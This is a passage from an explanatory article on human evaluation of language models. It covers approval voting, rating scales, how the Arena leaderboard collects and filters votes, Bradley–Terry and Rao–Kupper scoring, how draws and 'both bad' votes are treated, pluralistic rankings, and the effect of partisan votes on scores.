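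Approval voting can also favor a bland response. Suppose 60 percent of workers think A is excellent and B passable, and the other 40 percent accept only B. Everyone approves B, so B wins, although a majority prefers A. B may be the better choice for a live assistant that has to satisfy whoever is asking, but it is the wrong answer for a developer who wants to know which response people like most.

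Paying for approvals is harder than paying for single votes, because a worker who earns money for including the right answer could mark every option. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) proposes a payment rule to prevent this. A worker who doesn't select the correct answer loses the bonus, and otherwise the bonus depends on how many options the worker selected. Under certain assumptions about workers' beliefs, the paper proves that this is the only rule that makes honest answers the best strategy while paying as little as possible to workers who skip everything.

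However, the rule assumes that each question has one correct answer and that a worker who marks two options is unsure which is right. The rule would suit a question about Australia's capital, where a worker hesitates between Sydney and Canberra. When two replies are equally good, there is no single correct answer to use in calculating the bonus.

Rating each response on a scale gives more detail than a mark. If the scale has a point labeled "acceptable", as in the second round of the One For All study, a researcher can find the acceptable responses and also put them in order. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared ratings with three other methods on texts from four language models. They estimated how many participants each method would need to tell the models apart:

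| Method | Minutes per participant | Participants needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each text | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes/no question on each quality of each text | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choosing between two texts | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Ratings may have needed so few people because they distinguish a good text from a very good one, when both would get the same "yes". These estimates come from a pilot study with interviews of only five people per method, so the exact figures could change considerably. The choice of method made less difference to the ranking. Every method put GPT-4 first and a Mistral model last, and only the two models in the middle changed places.

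Ratings don't always distinguish between responses, however. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate responses from 1 to 10 often gave several of them the same number. Such ties make it harder to pick a single winner, but they are the right result when the responses are equally good.

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of having crowd workers evaluate chatbots and found that the best one depended on which models they were comparing. The right method also depends on what question the evaluator wants to answer.

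| Question | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do most workers like best? | Forced single choice, with the vote counts | Doesn't show whether the others, or even the winner, are acceptable |
| Which responses are acceptable, when time is short? | Select-all, with a box for "none of these" | Workers leave some acceptable responses blank |
| What share of workers accept each response? | A yes/no question for each response | Takes longer and doesn't rank the accepted responses |
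| Which one response would satisfy the most people? | Approval voting | A bland response can beat one that the majority prefers |
| Which response is best, and which others would do? | Select-all plus a favorite | Workers have to make two decisions per item |
| How good is each response? | A rating for each response, with a point labeled "acceptable" | People use the scale differently |

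## Draws and pooled votes on public leaderboards

When a voter sees only two responses, a draw option works much like select-all, because someone who likes both responses, or neither, doesn't have to name a winner. Public leaderboards collect many draws and pool them with the other votes to rank the models. The ranking's usefulness depends on how the site handles draws and how similar its voters are.

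### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, picks two new unnamed models after every vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that this happens even within a chat, so one chat can produce several votes on different pairs. According to LMArena's introduction to the site, visitors can choose a winner, call a tie, or rate both answers below standard.

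Video was the main exception to the rule of one voter per question, because people on the chat service Discord could vote on clips that others had requested. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this practice ended in March 2026, when voting moved to Arena's own site and only the person who wrote the request could vote.

Since May 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two models picked at random. Some votes therefore come from people who didn't set out to compare models. The requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

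Arena also discards some votes. If many visitors submit the same request, it keeps only a limited number of their votes. When Arena tightened this rule in July 2025, the rule removed about 10 percent of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor asked the models who they were.

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard for software and IT services listed 427 models and 3,086,586 votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 34 votes. Arena therefore needs a way to compare models that voters have rarely or never judged against each other.

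### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena first used Elo ratings, which move up or down after every vote, so the same votes in a different order give slightly different ratings. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one score and chooses the scores that fit all the votes at once. If *x* and *y* are the scores of models X and Y, the chance that X beats Y is

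*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*y* − *x*)/400)).

Suppose X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with Y. Its odds are 1.5 to 1, which the formula converts to a lead of 70 points. Suppose Y also beats Z twice as often as it loses, which is a lead of 120 points. The leads add up to 190 points, and the odds multiply to 3 to 1. The formula therefore predicts that X will beat Z 75 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

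The leading models have very similar scores. On the software leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,549 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,548, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifteenth with 1,527. According to the formula, Carbon should beat Argon in 50.1 percent of comparisons and GPT-6 Astra in 53.2 percent.

Arena extends the formula to correct for bias. If people choose the left answer 55 percent of the time when two models are equally good, being on the left is worth 35 points. The program estimates this bonus along with the scores and adds it to the left model's score before predicting the vote. It does the same for the advantage a model gets when its company also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the December 2025 announcement of the current ranking software, describes a similar extension for answer style.

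New and leading models appear in more comparisons than others. This can distort the scores when one score per model doesn't explain every result. A model may do well against some rivals and badly against others, and its score then depends on which rivals it met. Arena reduces this problem by giving less weight to pairs that meet often, but this widens the margin of error because the scores rely more heavily on pairs with few votes.

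### Ranks and rank spreads

With 1,000 votes, no draws and opponents whose scores are already known, the 95 percent interval for a model's score extends about 22 points in each direction, as much as the gap between first and fifteenth place on the software leaderboard. Narrowing the interval to 5 points in each direction takes about 18,500 votes. Showing that one model is one point ahead of another would take about 460,000 votes comparing those two directly.

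Arena used to give models the same rank when their intervals overlapped. In November 2025 it began giving every model a *raw rank*, which is simply its place when the scores are put in order, and a *rank spread*, which is the range of places it could plausibly hold. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as follows:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
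- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

Here is how the rule works for four invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,550 | 1,545 to 1,555 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 1,543 | 1,538 to 1,548 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 1,536 | 1,531 to 1,541 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| S | 1,520 | 1,515 to 1,525 | 4 | 4 |

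The spread is more informative than a shared rank because it shows that Q could be anywhere from first to third. Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this doesn't quite follow. P's and R's spreads overlap because each could be second, even though P's whole interval lies above R's. Comparing the intervals is a better way to tell whether two models are distinguishable.

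The raw rank also has a drawback. It puts Carbon first for a one-point lead over Argon, and most people who quote a leaderboard will quote the rank.

### Half a win and half a loss

These ties between models result from too few votes, whereas a draw is a single voter declining to name a winner. Ameli and Zhuang (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report that more than a third of the votes in Arena's data are draws. The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for draws, since the two models' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent.

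Leaderboards usually count a draw as half a win and half a loss for each model. Suppose that in 100 comparisons X wins 40, Y wins 20 and 40 are draws. X then has 40 + 20 = 60 wins and Y has 20 + 20 = 40, which puts X ahead by 70 points. If the leaderboard left out the draws, the same votes would give X 40 wins out of 60, or 67 percent, and a lead of 120 points.

Arena's leaderboard now combines both treatments. In the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, a visitor can skip the vote, and Arena uses only the votes that name a winner. If people skip whenever they see no difference, X's lead over Y will look like 120 points in these votes and 70 in the others. Some people who see no difference will presumably pick an answer anyway, which would narrow the gap. Still, as ordinary chats supply a larger share of the votes, scores could move apart even if the models don't change.

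### Both good and both bad

Counting a draw as half a win also hides why the voter didn't pick a winner. We can return to the 40 draws between X and Y and assume that whenever someone picked a winner, the winning answer was good and the losing one bad.

| | All 40 draws were "both good" | All 40 draws were "both bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that X answered well | 80 | 40 |
| Requests that Y answered well | 60 | 20 |
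| X's lead over Y | 70 points | 70 points |

X is twice as useful in the first case as in the second, but the leaderboard is the same in both. The scores only compare models with one another, so a site where every model failed most requests could have the same ranking as one where nearly all of them succeeded.

Arena's "both bad" option collects part of the missing information. A plain tie doesn't necessarily mean both answers were good, since a voter might use it for two equally mediocre ones. It is less clear how the site scores these two kinds of draw. *Human level representation?*, an online discussion about the site, quotes an older version of its Elo program, which counted both kinds as half a win for each model. LMArena's announcement of the current software doesn't explain how it scores either kind, although the program is public.

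Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which repackages Arena votes for research, scores a tie as 0.5 but a "both bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. If both models receive that zero, model X, with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 draws, averages 60 percent when all the draws are ties and 40 percent when they are all "both bad". This average reflects how useful the models were, but it does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, in which one model's loss has to be the other's win. A site could avoid the conflict by keeping its ranking as it is and publishing each model's share of "both bad" votes next to its score.

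Another suggestion in the same online discussion was to count "both bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. This would add an imaginary competitor to the ranking, and any model ranked below it would fall short of what voters expected. With the present buttons, the imaginary competitor could win but never lose, so the formula would push its score up without limit. The idea would also need a "both good" button, so that the imaginary competitor could lose to both models.

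In *Add "both bad" option*, a discussion about a site called Judge Arena, one of its operators argued that "A", "B" and "tie" already cover every case. Adding "both bad", the operator said, would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre", slow people down and complicate the scores. A user asked how, without that option, the results could reflect tasks that every model fails. The three options do cover every answer to the question of which response is better, and they are enough if a site only wants a ranking and scores all draws alike. But no combination of them shows whether either response was good enough, which is what the user was asking about.

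### Draws on easy questions

A more basic objection to the half-win rule is that it counts a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, when the question may only have been easy. For example, two assistants that differ greatly in ability will both correctly name the capital of France.

The assumption directly affects Elo ratings. Suppose one model leads another by 100 points, so its expected score is 0.64. A draw gives it only 0.5. If the system moves ratings by 10 times the difference, the leader loses 1.4 points and the other model gains them. Every draw therefore moves the two ratings closer together.

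Researchers tested leaving both ratings unchanged after a draw, using three collections of real arena votes. They used the resulting ratings to predict the outcomes of comparisons, including draws. Under all four rating systems tested, ignoring draws when updating ratings made the predictions 1 to 3 percent more accurate in relative terms. For example, a system that was right 50 percent of the time would instead be right 50.5 to 51.5 percent of the time.

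The gain is small, but it is surprising that discarding more than a third of the evidence produces any gain. The same researchers found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated very easy, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. If 35 percent of other questions end in a draw, about 48 percent of very easy ones would. The likelihood of a draw had little relation to how close the two models' ratings were.

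Suppose two assistants on a leaderboard, X and Y, always draw on easy questions, and X wins 70 percent of the time on hard ones.

| Share of easy questions | X's lead if a draw is half a win | X's lead if the site ignores draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 points | 147 points |
| 50% | 70 points | 147 points |
| 80% | 28 points | 147 points |

If draws count as half-wins, Y can catch up merely because visitors start asking easier questions. Ignoring draws removes this effect and measures how the models compare when they differ, which is more useful to someone with hard questions. But a person whose questions are mostly easy would hardly notice which model they were using, so a lead of 147 points would mislead them. Both figures are correct, and a site could report the share of draws so that readers can tell which one applies to them.

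In the experiment, rating systems did slightly better without draws than when they treated every draw as a sign that the two models were equal. Draws may still contain information about the models. A very weak model would get some easy questions wrong, so a draw with a strong model is evidence in a model's favor. A system that used draws more carefully might do better than either approach.

### A threshold for draws

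Ameli and Zhuang take the second approach and give draws their own place in the formula. Their starting point is the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which a voter names a winner only if one answer seems better by more than a certain threshold. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of X and Y, where a lead of 400 points makes a model ten times as strong, and let *t* stand for the threshold. Then

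X wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *tb*),

Y wins with probability *b*/(*b* + *ta*),

and the rest of the comparisons are draws. When *t* = 1 there are no draws and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. A larger *t* means that voters need a bigger difference before they choose. With *t* = 2, the results are:

| X's lead | X wins | Draw | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 33% | 33% | 33% |
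| 100 points | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| 400 points | 83% | 12% | 5% |

This statistical model treats a draw as evidence that two models are close, and the site estimates the strength of that evidence from the votes instead of fixing it in advance. For the 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 draws, the best fit is a lead of 85 points. Counting each draw as half a win gives 70 points, and ignoring draws gives 120.

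The finding that draws have little to do with closeness may not contradict the threshold model, at least for leading models. In the table, a lead of 100 points lowers the share of draws by only two percentage points, and the first fifteen models on the software leaderboard are within 22 points of each other. A fair test would need pairs hundreds of points apart, where the threshold model predicts far fewer draws.

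Easy questions are a more serious problem for a method that uses a single threshold *t* for all questions, because it can't account for a draw being 1.37 times as likely on the very easy ones. An obvious remedy is to let *t* vary with the question, so that a draw counts for little on an easy question and more on a hard one. Someone would then have to rate the difficulty of millions of requests, presumably with a language model, and any errors in those ratings would affect the scores.

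### The same results from different voters

A better treatment of draws would still produce one score per model, as though all voters wanted the same thing. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show what this can conceal. They imagine six models, A to F, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60 percent of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40 percent rank them in exactly the reverse order:

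| Share of users | Favorite | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| 40% | F | E | D | C | B | A |

In both populations, whichever two models a site compares, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins 60 percent of the votes. The second population produces this result with ten equal groups, each of which ranks the models differently. A leaderboard based only on votes between pairs ranks the models from A to F in both populations and can't tell them apart.

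Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the second population, A is the favorite of 50 percent of users, B of 30 percent and C of 20 percent, so everyone finds their favorite. In the first, 40 percent of users try the three models they like least. More votes wouldn't help tell the two populations apart, because both would still produce the same percentages.

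If A beats B and B beats C, each 60 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A will beat C 69 percent of the time, but the actual figure here is also 60. A researcher who checked the fit would learn that one score per model doesn't explain the votes. But the misfit is the same in both populations, so the researcher couldn't tell from it whether anyone was badly served.

### A leaderboard for more than one taste

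Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different standard for rankings, *local stability*. For any number *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users should prefer any one excluded model to all of the top *k*. In the first population, 40 percent of users prefer F to A, B and C, which exceeds the limit of one third. Replacing C with F solves the problem, since 60 percent of users then have A and the other 40 percent have F. The top two could remain A and B, because the limit for two models is one half.

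To find such a ranking without knowing everyone's preferences, the researchers adapt a method from the theory of elections:

1. Ask a sample of users to compare many pairs of models.
2. Choose a small group of models that suits a large share of them.
3. Set aside the users whom this group suits well enough.
4. Repeat the procedure with the remaining users, and add the new models to the list.

A simpler version adds one model per round and ranks the models in the order in which they joined.

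The researchers tested both versions in a simulation based on Arena's votes, using the top 20 models and treating each of the 20 largest request categories as a group of users with similar tastes. When users stayed close to their group's typical ranking, the top four and the top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule. When tastes varied more within groups, only the top five did. When they varied a great deal, no set of top models broke it, because no large group agreed on a model that had been left out. The new rankings met the standard every time.

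The researchers can prove much less than they observed. Their guarantee for a single list of *k* models allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 16 times the limit of 1/*k*. For a top ten, that is 160 percent of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The proven factor for a whole ranking is at least four times larger, so that guarantee rules out nothing for the first 64 places. The case for the method therefore rests on the simulations, which used invented users in place of real ones with complete rankings.

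This method is also hard to use in practice because it needs many comparisons from the same person, and the number grows with the length of the list. Visitors to Arena can leave after one vote. The method has to select each pair based on that person's earlier votes, so the researchers couldn't run it on the votes Arena already has. It also assumes that a person who prefers X to Y always does so, but someone may want one model for help with a program and another for a wedding speech.

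Readers would also have to get used to a new meaning of rank. The list would be a good set of models to try, but third place would no longer mean third best. In the first population, F would be in third place although 60 percent of users like it least.

Separate leaderboards are a simpler remedy when people disagree because they have different tasks. Arena has rankings for eight groups of occupations and for expert requests, which make up 5.5 percent of all requests. In February 2026 it also released Max, which Arena describes as sending each request to the most capable model for it. Max does the same job as One For All, with more than 5 million votes to learn from. Neither separate leaderboards nor Max helps when two people send the same request but one wants a brief answer and the other a thorough one. Such differences were a common reason for disagreement in the annotation studies, and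 a ranking for each occupation would still average over them.

### Careless and partisan votes

Pooling also mixes careful votes with careless ones. LMArena argues that its votes are of high quality because visitors are unpaid, judge answers to their own questions, and face no pressure to vote when unsure. These conditions remove the crowd worker's incentive to click quickly for the money, but they don't give visitors a reason to read two long answers to the end. Some people also have a stake in which model wins.

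Random clicks, unlike partisan votes, make two models look more alike without favoring either. Position bias has the same effect after shuffling. Suppose X would win 60 percent of votes against Y if nobody clicked at random. If one vote in ten is a random click, X wins 0.9 × 60 + 5 = 59 percent, and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 63. More votes can make up for this.

If a model would win half of its comparisons on merit, but one vote in ten is partisan and goes to it regardless of the answers, it wins 55 percent and gains 35 points. That is more than the gap between fifteenth place and first on the software leaderboard. Even if only one vote in 50 were partisan, the gain would be 7 points, enough to lift GPT-6 Astra from fifteenth place to a tie for ninth. If the partisan share stays the same, collecting more votes doesn't correct the score and only narrows the margin of error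 around the wrong value.

The ranking is so sensitive because the leading models have similar scores. A model that trails them by 200 points would still be far behind after gaining 35. Partisan votes therefore do the most harm at the top of the leaderboard, where people pay the most attention.

Arena responded in September 2025 by starting to filter out votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, because it considered these votes arbitrary and not reflective of response quality. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. This suggests that the kinds of bad votes the filters detect had little effect on the rankings, but it is weaker evidence about other bad votes, because Arena can't tell from a filter how many it missed and didn't state in its changelog how many votes it removed.

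Honest, attentive visitors can also vote for a false answer, because many of them, like the crowd workers asked about a stranger's fuel gauge, don't know the right one. In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by preference and by factual accuracy, which votes alone can't measure.
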